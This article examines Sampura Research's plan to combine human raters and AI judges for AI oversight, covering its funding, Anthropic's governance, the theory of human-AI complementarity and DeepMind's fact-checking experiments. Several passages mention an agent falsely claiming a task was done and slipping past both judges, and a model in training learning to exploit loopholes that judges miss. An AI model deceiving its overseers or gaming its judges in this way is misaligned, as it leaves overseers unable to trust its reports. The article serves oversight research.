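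Labels are a harder problem. The founders want to cover cultural bias, unsafe interactions with children and dependence on AI companions, and the same commenter pointed out that reasonable people could disagree about the right verdict in such cases. Suppose someone talks to a companion app for four hours every evening, and six out of ten raters call this unhealthy dependence while four call it a comfort to a lonely person. If Sampura uses the majority's answer as the label, a judge that always sides with the majority scores 100%, and the score doesn't show that the raters disagreed. Another reader asked about cases where what people say they want conflicts with what they do. For example, a user might tell an assistant to keep them off social media at night, then order it at midnight to open a social media app.

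Careful discussion of the kind Bridgers describes could resolve some disagreements between raters, and Sampura could record how raters split on the rest. But Shi and colleagues accepted only tasks with reliable labels, a rule that favours questions with agreed answers. The founders' argument about values is strongest on questions that lack agreed answers, so a leaderboard built by the same rule would leave out much of what they think people are needed for.

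The commenter also applied the founders' point about specifications to the leaderboard, which is itself a specification of what a good judge does. If Sampura keeps whatever raises the score, its judges may become good at the leaderboard's items and no better at oversight. The founders plan to keep adding datasets and to check that their methods still work as models change. New items make it harder to succeed by fitting the old ones, but they don't help with kinds of failure that nobody has thought to include, which are also the kinds most likely to get past a lab's existing checks.

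Finally, the founders say they want to help safety more than they help AI's general capabilities, but also that their methods must work on datasets about capabilities. The commenter saw these aims as directly opposed. A judge that is better at recognising correct code can catch an agent's hidden mistakes, but a lab can also use its verdicts as a reward to train a stronger coding model. Sampura intends to choose mostly safety-related test items, which influences the methods it develops but not what a lab does with them. The founders could argue instead that the world is better off if oversight and capabilities improve together. The commenter allowed that this might be true but called it a subtler claim, and it needs its own argument. One might be that labs already have strong commercial reasons to improve judges of code and mathematics, so a small nonprofit adds little there and may add more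 on safety.

### If AI turns out to be the better judge

Jain and Jacob accept that AI may turn out to be the best evaluator of AI, but they object to assuming from the start that people have nothing to contribute. Goodtech's headline calls the idea of AI controlling AI an illusion, which overstates their position. Jain also cites a "fundamental feeling" that people should have some oversight of how AI develops, a reason that no experiment could overturn.

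The leaderboard could show that they are wrong about accuracy, since it will include AI-only judges. However, Sampura, whose purpose is to build hybrids, will choose the items, run the comparison and enter its own judges. Seemingly minor decisions could affect the ranking, such as whether an AI-only judge's computing budget may match a hybrid's total budget for computing and raters. A hybrid that wins by one point at fifty times the cost would take first place, though few labs would have reason to use it for most of their records. Sampura could guard against these problems by publishing the cost of each verdict beside the accuracy, and by letting an outside group keep some test items hidden from Sampura's developers.

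## Who pays, and what the money allows

Until 2026 Rishub Jain ran his research on the budget of a student project. SPAR gave him $16,000 for autumn 2025 and $20,000 for spring 2026, according to his funding request on Manifund. He set aside $16,000 of the spring money to pay human participants, $3,500 to run AI models and $500 to host the rating platform. He also listed another $30,000 in needs, including $4,000 for two months of Claude subscriptions for the half of his mentees who didn't have one.

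Sampura plans to spend about $1 million a quarter on computing and human data, fifty times the spring budget for a similar period. The money comes from a Coefficient Giving grant, which Sampura Research puts at $11 million, with $7 million for the first year and another $4 million pledged. The Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle reports $6.5 million raised and $4.2 million pledged, to cover 18 months. The amounts match after rounding, and $11 million would last about 19 months at $7 million a year. In both accounts, more than a third of the money is pledged but not yet received.

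Computing and human data will take about $4 million of the first year's $7 million, leaving $3 million for salaries, premises and all other expenses for a team of fewer than ten. Sampura advertised salaries from £100,000 for junior staff to £290,000 (about $395,000) for the most experienced, and planned to hire about four people by January 2027. Eight people earning £200,000 each would cost roughly $2.2 million a year before employer's taxes and rent, so the budget would cover them but leave little to spare. Jain told Bloomberg that he would have more resources for his own work outside Google, even though the company spends billions on AI.

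The larger budget matters most for measuring small gains. In the study by Xu and colleagues, combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 percentage points. Suppose a judge gets 88% of 2,000 items right. Chance alone leaves a margin of about 1.4 points either side of that score, at the usual 95% level of confidence, so a gain of half a point could easily be luck. With 20,000 items the margin shrinks to about 0.45 points. (Testing two judges on the same items usually narrows the margin on the difference between them.)

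Having three raters spend five minutes each on every one of those 20,000 items would cost $100,000 at $20 an hour. That is a tenth of Sampura's quarterly budget and five times what SPAR gave Jain for a whole term. Experts at $150 an hour would cost $750,000 for the same work. Sampura can therefore afford to measure ordinary raters precisely, but it will have to use experts sparingly.

### Why the funder asked for a bigger plan

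Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety research. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Its spending on technical AI safety, security and training for the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

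Coefficient Giving's staff now encourage ambitious requests as a matter of policy, as they did with Jain, and urge grantees they believe in to ask for more computing and higher salaries. They also think many people at frontier labs could achieve more by starting their own projects. Through *Project Tailwind*, they are looking for "philanthropic founders" and offer a bounty to anyone who refers a successful one.

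Coefficient gives two main reasons for the hurry. It thinks AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use that money well. On this reasoning, a dollar is worth more to a young organisation now than in two years. That supports funding many safety projects quickly, whether or not human-AI judging is the right one.

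The hurry also limits what an outsider can infer from a grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient first spoke with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman about 12 days before it approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an institute. It still turns down many proposals, including some it considers good, and says that its main constraint is staff time. Sampura's $11 million therefore shows that a few well-informed people found the founders and their plan promising, but it is very weak evidence that the plan will work.

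Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution (formerly Sequent), received far more. In July 2026 it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient, six weeks after their first conversation. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that this is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit. Resolution recruited its founding team from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment.

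The grant is $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. Resolution wants to automate part of alignment research, so it has to pay for people and for AI models that help with the reasoning. It has ruled out large training runs. It promises pay well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer, but concedes it can't match the shares that frontier labs give their staff.

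### What investors pay for

Nonprofits have no owners, so they have no shares to offer. A company can sell shares and raise much larger sums, but the buyers then have a claim on its future profits. They usually pay for what the company's AI might be able to do. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that investors have valued Ineffable Intelligence at $5 billion. Former DeepMind researchers lead the start-up, but it is not a safety company. Its founders want to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

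Anthropic, started in 2021 by founders who had left OpenAI, is the most important example of former lab researchers using investors' money with safety as the stated purpose. The table compares its finances with those of the other ventures. A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company, so only the grants, budgets and share sale are money that someone provided or promised.

| Organisation | Legal form | Sum | What the sum measures | Date |
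| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain's SPAR project | Part of a research programme | $18,000 | One term's budget, including $2,000 from Jain | Autumn 2025 |
| Jain's SPAR project | Part of a research programme | $20,000 | One term's budget | Spring 2026 |
| Sampura Research | Nonprofit | $11 million | Grant, including $4 million pledged | August 2026 |
| Resolution | Nonprofit | $160 million | Grant, including $52 million with conditions | July 2026 |
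| Ineffable Intelligence | Company | $5 billion | Valuation | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | $380 billion | Valuation in a private funding round | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | $81 billion | Sale of shares to the public | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | $1.5 trillion | Valuation at the price of that sale | November 2026 |

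### Anthropic as a precedent

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell its shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before such a sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This requirement leaves the directors a lot of discretion, so it matters who chooses them.

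The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder business, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the Trust's shares nor the founders' special share pays its holder anything. Outside investors can therefore buy billions of dollars of stock without getting control of the company.

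These safeguards protect the company from its investors better than from its founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back (Fortune, 2026). The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its staff. Under Anthropic's own rules, a similar alliance of leaders and staff could defeat the Trust.

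Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion when Fortune (2026) profiled it in December 2025, and at $965 billion by the following June. Quartz (2026) reported that its revenue was $10 billion in 2025 and had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, and calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the public sale and still had $131 billion of it. Strong demand allowed Anthropic to sell 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. It priced them at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, according to Krudy (2026).

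Anthropic's defenders can argue that safety and scale go together, because a company that trains frontier models can study them directly and a rich one can afford to turn business away. Anthropic put business at risk when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that the company might make choices that seem to conflict with its purely commercial interests, and that investors should already know its values. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's filing warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

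The opposing view is that capital changes the mission. Mowshowitz read the same filing and thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible, playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He describes its core business plan as building AI that improves AI, which Anthropic says it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. This is close to what Benton resigned over. Anthropic will let in outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. By Mowshowitz's estimate, it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, which is about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

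The Pentagon refusal is evidence for Anthropic's defenders, because the company risked something by refusing. But the refusal concerned what customers may do with a model, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would delay a more capable model while competitors released theirs. On that question the critics have the better case, because a company with such large computing bills needs to keep growing, and Anthropic has told investors that it won't slow down alone. Its success shows that founders with a safety mission can raise enormous sums and keep formal control, but nobody can know whether the world would be safer if they had stayed at OpenAI.

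### How the source of money affects what people publish

Employees who own shares in their company have a reason to keep quiet about its failures, because bad news can make them poorer. Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can also sue over misleading statements. Its lawyers therefore want it to disclose serious risks, but in wording that commits it to as little as possible. This may explain why Nolan found a warning about human extinction in Anthropic's filing, while Mowshowitz complained that the company treated the subject vaguely and briefly.

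Sampura has no shares to protect, so it can publish a leaderboard on which its own judges lose. If it sold its judges to the labs, publishing bad results could lose it customers. For example, a firm that sells AI oversight to three labs might discover that one lab's model regularly fools its judge. Publishing the result would warn everyone else, but it might cost the firm a third of its revenue. If the firm told only that lab, outsiders would still have a false idea of how well the judge works. Sampura runs on grants, so it doesn't face this choice for now, but it will still need the labs' goodwill if it wants them to use what it builds.

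METR has dealt with the problem by refusing some money. It takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, it told Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). In practice it has usually been stricter than that and has turned donations down. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large labs. (Transformer has a tie of its own to declare, since Coefficient is its main funder.)

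Labs also pay for outside research through shared funds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have contributed to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, alongside several charitable donors. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team ran, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. When an intermediary chooses the projects, it is harder for a lab to punish a researcher for an unwelcome result. But the sums are tiny by the labs' standards. The AI Safety Fund started with a little over $10 million, about as much as Coefficient has promised Sampura alone.

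Relying on a single donor puts pressure on an organisation to report good results. Sampura's $11 million is about 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year, but Sampura has named no other backer. If its first 18 months show that people add nothing to an AI judge, it will have to report that while asking the same donor for more money. Resolution has also said Coefficient will be its only funder at first, but it lists evidence that alignment is hard among the results it might produce, which makes a disappointing finding easier to publish. FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, is less vulnerable to one donor changing its mind. Its backers include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

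### Ties between the donor and a lab

Coefficient has close personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded it as Open Philanthropy, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had since hired him. He is married to Daniela Amodei and led the work on the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, according to Transformer. Coefficient has also had a financial tie through Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. That doesn't establish what he owns now, or that any of Sampura's money came from Anthropic shares. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

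Some campaigners suspect that the ties influence which organisations get money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal doesn't prove that, since Coefficient turns down many applicants. Transformer describes a less deliberate risk. Many people at the organisations that watch Anthropic share a worldview with its employees, so they might overlook the same problems even if no donor asks them for anything.

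The financial ties will probably grow. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though the pledges aren't legally binding. Transformer estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the February valuation. At the price of the November sale, they would be worth about four times as much if the founders' percentage stakes had stayed the same. Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for new wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI.

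Sampura's leaderboard will compare judges built on competing companies' models, and a grant to Sampura could one day include money from Anthropic's founders. If a judge built on Claude then came first, Anthropic's rivals could fairly question the result even if the test was sound. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do such reviews.

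TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a further problem. Redwood Research, which helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, depends on Coefficient's grants. If the next round of grants comes from AI shares, a fall in their price would cut the budget for checking AI companies just when those companies were under the most pressure to spend less on safety. This risk applies only to wealth that donors still hold as shares. Once an Anthropic employee sells stock and gives the cash to a foundation, that money no longer depends on the company's fortunes. Sampura's present grant predates Anthropic's share sale, so the risk would first affect it when it needs to raise more.

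## When a person and an AI together can beat both

Separate accuracy scores for people and AI can't show whether combining them will help. A lab needs both to judge the same items to find out, so Sampura has to spend heavily on human data.

Shi and colleagues describe the possible results with the symbols A and H. A is 1 when the AI is right about an item and 0 when it is wrong, and H works the same way for the human. P is the share of items for which something is true.

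Opportunity = P(H=1, A=0)

Risk = P(H=0, A=1)

The opportunity is the share of items on which switching from the AI's answer to the person's would correct a mistake, and the risk is the share on which it would introduce one.

Suppose a person and an AI each judge 1,000 records. Both are right on 620, only the AI is right on 180, only the person is right on 80, and both are wrong on 120. The AI scores 80% and the person 70%. The opportunity is the 8% of records that only the person gets right, and the risk is the 18% that only the AI gets right. An oracle router, a hypothetical system that picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, would get 880 records right.

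Oracle accuracy = P(A=1) + opportunity = 80% + 8% = 88%

Oracle's gain over the better source = the smaller of opportunity and risk = 8 points

The oracle beats the AI by the opportunity and the person by the risk, so its lead over the better of the two is the smaller of those amounts. This limit applies only to choosing between two existing answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that on questions with several possible answers, a person and an AI who exchange information may settle on one that neither proposed at first. For example, a person might suspect an agent's payment while the AI suspects the agent's email, and by comparing notes they might find that the real fault is a deleted file.

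### What a real router gains

A real router corrects some of the AI's mistakes and makes some of its right answers wrong. The router's accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the share of items the router corrects, minus the share it makes wrong.

Suppose the lab sends people the 200 records on which the AI is least confident. People get 140 of them right, where the AI would have got 110. They might, for example, correct 50 of the AI's wrong answers and spoil 20 of its right ones. The AI keeps its 690 right answers on the other 800, so the total is 830, or 83%. Sending these records to people helps because the AI's accuracy drops to 55% on them, while people score 70%, the same as on the rest.

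Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved that a combination of a person and an AI must meet two conditions to beat both, provided it accepts every verdict on which they agree. When they disagree, the person must be right in more than half the cases where the combination uses the person's verdict, and the AI must be right in more than half the cases where it uses the AI's. If the AI is more accurate overall, the condition on the person is enough. In the example, people are right in 50 of the 70 cases where overruling the AI changes the result.

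Campagner and colleagues then looked at seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and made a final decision. The clinicians' overrides failed the test in four sets, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the clinicians alone. The researchers call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that these clinicians mostly trusted the AI too little. Radiologists reading knee scans kept a wrong diagnosis against correct advice 238 times and a right diagnosis against wrong advice 202 times. They gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong one only 21 times. The other three sets that failed have the same pattern.

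### How assistance can raise accuracy and still do harm

Now suppose the lab shows people the AI's notes before they judge the 1,000 records. The AI's own verdicts stay the same.

| | Without assistance | With assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 620 | 700 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 100 |
| Only the human right | 80 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 120 | 170 |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Human accuracy | 70% | 73% |
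| Oracle accuracy | 88% | 83% |

Human accuracy rises by three points, so a lab that measured only its raters would conclude that the notes had helped. But the opportunity, meaning the records that people get right and the AI gets wrong, has fallen from 80 to 30. People now follow the AI more often whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises from 77.5% to 87.5% on the records it gets right and falls from 40% to 15% on those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy still rises because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong.

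For oversight, the 50 mistakes that people now miss matter more than the 80 extra records they get right. The AI had already judged those 80 records correctly, so a lab that has its verdicts gains nothing. People used to catch the 50 mistakes, which the AI missed, and now neither does. If one of these is a scheduling agent's false claim to have told every guest about a change, the person and the AI both accept it, and training on their verdicts would reward it. Even the oracle now scores only 83%, the same as the simple router scored with unassisted people.

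A person who always followed the AI would score 80%, but the opportunity would be zero. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that the only remaining reasons to involve a person would then be legal or ethical. Useful assistance has to make people better at the items the AI gets wrong, so researchers have to report human accuracy on those items separately.

### Routing by confidence

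Most routers use confidence to guess whether the person or the AI is right. A lab can measure the AI's confidence by asking it for a number or by counting how often it repeats the same answer, while human raters usually choose a point on a scale.

Threshold routing, the rule in the grocery example, uses the person's answer when the AI's confidence is below a set threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold by trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on items with known answers and keeping the one that gave the highest combined accuracy. Only items below the threshold need a person, but the rule doesn't account for how sure the person is.

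Another rule uses the answer of whichever is more confident, the person or the AI. If the AI is 70% confident and the person 55%, this rule uses the AI's answer, while a rule requiring the AI to be at least 75% confident would use the person's. To apply the comparison rule, the lab needs a human verdict on every item, which is practical in a small evaluation but not across millions of monitoring records. Xu and colleagues also tested a compromise that uses the person's answer only when the AI's confidence is below one level and the person's is above another.

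Comparing a person's confidence with an AI's makes sense only if "70%" means the same thing for both. That depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. But even when both are perfectly calibrated, using the more confident one's answer to each item can give worse results than either alone. Suppose an AI reports 70% confidence on each of 1,000 items and gets 700 right. A person is 90% sure of 500 items and gets 450 right, and is 60% sure of the other 500 and gets 300 right. The combination uses the person's answers for the first 500 and the AI's for the rest. If the AI gets only 225 of the rest right, the combination gets 675 right, fewer than the AI's 700 or the person's 750.

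*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a general version of this for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a rule uses only each side's calibrated confidence. To guarantee that it never does worse than the less accurate side, it must essentially rely on the same side every time, except when the other is completely certain. The theorem concerns guarantees, so comparing confidences may still work well on a particular set of tasks. But a lab can't know this from calibration alone, so it has to find out how the AI performs on the items people are unsure about.

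### Why good calibration isn't enough

Threshold routing depends mainly on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

An AI that is right on 800 of 1,000 items and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no confidence threshold can separate its 200 mistakes from its correct answers. An AI that reports 99% confidence when it is right and 97% when it is wrong is badly calibrated, but sending people every item below 98% confidence would show them all of its mistakes and nothing else, so the router would do as well as the oracle.

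Researchers can improve calibration by using items with known answers to rescale the confidence scores. The usual methods keep the items in the same order, so they can't make a poor signal much better at finding mistakes. This is a problem for safety work because every measure of the AI's confidence on Xu and colleagues' deception tasks had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Threshold routing also never sends a confidently wrong answer to a person. In the 1,000-record example, the AI was wrong on 90 of the 200 records it was least sure about. Its other 110 mistakes were among the 800 records that no person saw, and people would have corrected 30 of those mistakes. The lab could raise the threshold to catch these 30, but the same 800 records include 160 that the AI gets right and the person gets wrong. If the lab sent people every record, accuracy would fall to the 70%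 they score alone.

A lab could instead ask one person about every record and have a second person decide whenever the first disagrees with the AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies this rule, which can catch confident mistakes because disagreement triggers the extra check. In the example, the person and the AI disagree on 260 records, and the AI is right on 180 of them. If each record needs a yes or no, the second person would have to be right on more than 69% of these 260 to beat the AI alone. The first person was right on only 31%, and people tend to make similar mistakes. In the paper's simulations, the rule did better than a majority vote of three people when the AI was the more accurate side, but that is easier than beating the AI alone.

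### Learning when to defer

Learning to defer, which Sampura plans to try, takes account of the person's weaknesses as well as the AI's uncertainty. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is bad at recognising the kind without pigment. A router based on the model's confidence would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

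Earlier methods charged a model a fixed penalty for every case it passed on. Madras and colleagues replaced the penalty with the person's actual error on that case. The system tries to make this total as small as possible over its training items, where s is 1 if it hands an item to the person and 0 if it keeps it:

Total loss = sum of [(1 − s) × AI's error + s × person's error]

If the person were equally reliable on every item, this would be equivalent to a fixed penalty. The method is useful because people are more reliable on some items than others.

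*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that accuracy is highest when the system hands over an item whenever the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right about it. Both probabilities have to be estimated for each item from what the AI can see, though the person may know more, such as the result of a test that the AI never received.

They also showed why it can be a mistake to train the AI first and add a router later. Suppose an expert judges the larger of two groups of records perfectly. A simple model trained on all the records has to fit both groups and does badly on both. If the lab trains the model and router together, the model can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one. Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training rewards the correct answer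 on every item, and also rewards "defer" on items the expert got right.

They expect this to help most when the model or its training data is limited, so it may matter less for a frontier model. Sampura could still train a separate router for a model it can't retrain. Training the router would require many items that both a rater and the model have judged, since at an opportunity of 8%, 1,000 items contain only 80 examples of the corrections the router has to find. The router would also learn how particular raters performed under particular conditions. Raters improve with practice and react differently to different kinds of assistance, which is why Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target".

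### When people and AI make the same mistakes

A person and an AI have less opportunity to do better together than either would alone when they get the same items wrong. Shi and colleagues measure this overlap by "excess joint error", the share of items both get wrong minus the share they would both get wrong if their mistakes were unrelated. In the unassisted example, unrelated mistakes would coincide on 30% × 20% = 6% of records. They actually coincide on 12%, so the excess is 6 percentage points.

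Opportunity = P(H=1) × P(A=0) − excess joint error = 70% × 20% − 6% = 8%

Without the excess, the opportunity would be 14% and the oracle would score 94%. Assistance nearly doubles the excess, to 11.6 points, and raises the overlap from 0.33 to 0.65. The overlap between Sonnet and Gemini was 0.60 on the same scale, so the assisted people in this example would be a less independent check than a second AI.

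Knowing why people and AI differ helps to identify tasks where they overlap less. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a team could gain from what it does gain, and trace the potential gain to differences in information and ability. For example, an employee may know that an unfamiliar payee is the company's new landlord, while the AI is more reliable at checking a long record against its instructions. Shared sources reduce the potential gain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and AI may rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions. If a rater checks a claim by searching the web and finds the same wrong article that the AI learned from, the rater's agreement adds little.

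*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of overlap using 4,800 distorted photographs, which 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted into 16 categories. The study estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people. A person paired with a network could therefore beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, but only if the person and the network were about equally accurate. A lower correlation would allow a wider gap in accuracy, up to a limit. This is weaker evidence for Sampura's bet than it may appear, because a pair that beats other pairs may not beat its better member working alone. The study also found that simply asking people whether their confidence was low, medium or high raised the combined accuracy on the most distorted pictures from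 70.7% to 72.2%.

Overlap is a bigger problem when nobody knows how good the AI is, as often happens when a lab applies a judge to a new kind of behaviour. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person can be certain of gaining from an AI's estimates. The person knows how the AI's estimates relate to their own, but not exactly how well they track the truth. A gain is certain only if:

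largest possible overlap in errors < weakest possible link between the AI's estimates and the truth × share of the person's estimates that is noise

If the link is at least 0.5 and 40% of the variation in the person's estimates is noise, the AI's advice is guaranteed to help only if the overlap is below 0.2. For a more skilled judge, with only 10% noise, the overlap must be below 0.05. The guarantee is only that people will do better than they would alone, not better than the AI. Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors overlapped on forecasting questions. Telling a model to concentrate on what others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it.

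### What theory cannot settle

Researchers have to measure the size of the opportunity separately for each combination of tasks, people and model, because it changes with all three and the formulas don't determine it. If the AI is right 80% of the time and people are right 70% of the time, the opportunity could be anything from 0 to 20%.

Theory cannot establish how long a person and an AI together will keep beating either one alone. People have less to add as the AI approaches perfection, but they might stop adding anything well before that. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two partly overlap, and so counts the shared evidence twice. If neither has prior knowledge, the paper's formula implies that the assisted person does worse than the AI alone once the AI's evidence is about 2.7 times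 as precise as the person's with an overlap of 0.25, or about 1.6 times as precise with an overlap of 0.5.

The person in this model makes a mistake that a better method might avoid. Byun and Wilder show that someone who knows exactly how the errors are related can benefit from any information the AI adds. The same reasoning applies to what a person adds to an AI. Better ways of combining judgements could therefore keep people useful for longer, but only experiments with successive models can show how much longer.

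Training raises a further difficulty, because it changes the answers that the judges see. Suppose an AI judge misses 5% of bad answers and a person misses 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both have to approve an answer, only 1% of bad answers get through. But a model that produces 100,000 bad answers in training will still get about 1,000 past both judges. If those answers have something in common, the model can learn to produce more of them, and the share that gets through will rise even though neither judge has become worse. Adding a person makes such loopholes rarer, but whether they are rare enough depends on how readily training finds them.

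## The DeepMind fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues tested both routes to complementarity, routing and assistance, on the task of deciding whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini was true. Their AI was better at this than the people they hired, but people and AI together beat the AI alone, by 1.6 percentage points when the people worked unaided and by 3.6 points in the best version.

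The work predates the October 2025 paper that reports it in full. Bridgers (2024) described the experiments in a July talk, *Scalable Oversight*, but had no results to share yet. In December 2024, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues published a blog post with the same title as the paper, which is probably why Bloomberg dated the paper to 2024.

### How the experiment worked

The team wanted a task that people already found hard but that had fairly objective answers. Bridgers explained that fact-checking suited them because the AI was better at it than the raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. The team could therefore take the experts' answers as correct and measure how close the raters and AI came to them when working together.

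The 1,918 test sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a representative example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and raters check the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Raters could read the whole answer but judged only the one sentence, because good labels are easier to collect for a sentence than for a page. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate", and the majority decided the label. The team dropped a sentence if any of the three thought it needed no checking.

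The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply and gives its verdicts. For example, when checking a sentence that describes strawberries as a good source of vitamin C, the AI finds one page saying that adults need 40 mg a day and another saying that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, and it rates the sentence accurate. A separate program prevents the AI from inventing quotations by checking that each one matches the search results word for word, though the AI can still choose a misleading quotation.

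The team ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and threw out answers in the wrong format, which left about 33. The AI's rating was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed with that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 answers were "accurate", the AI's rating was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

The human raters were recruited through Prolific, took a short tutorial, had to pass a quiz and could search the web as they worked. The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. This probably makes the raters look slightly less accurate than they were, because the AI always gave a definite verdict and raters who guessed would sometimes have been right.

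### What routing gained

In the first wave of experiments, 475 people rated the whole set without help, giving each sentence about 5.5 ratings. Even their majority vote was less accurate than the AI, at 80.6% against 87.7%. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

The researchers then used threshold routing, which replaced the AI's verdict with the raters' majority vote wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The raters' vote decided 280 sentences, about one in seven. The figures below for the other 1,638 are calculated from those the paper reports.

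| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | Accuracy of the human majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All sentences | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The AI's accuracy was about 32 percentage points lower on the sentences it was unsure about than on the rest, while people's was only about 11 points lower. Using the human verdicts on those 280 sentences therefore corrected about 30 more of the AI's verdicts than it made wrong, which raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%. A gain this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.012), and a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

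The gain of 30 sentences out of 1,918 was small because most of the AI's mistakes were on sentences it was confident about, which people didn't review. It got about 236 sentences wrong, and about 125 of these were above the confidence threshold. Even if the raters had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, the hybrid would have scored only about 93.5%. Sending more sentences to people wouldn't have solved this, since they did about ten points worse than the AI on the sentences it was confident about.

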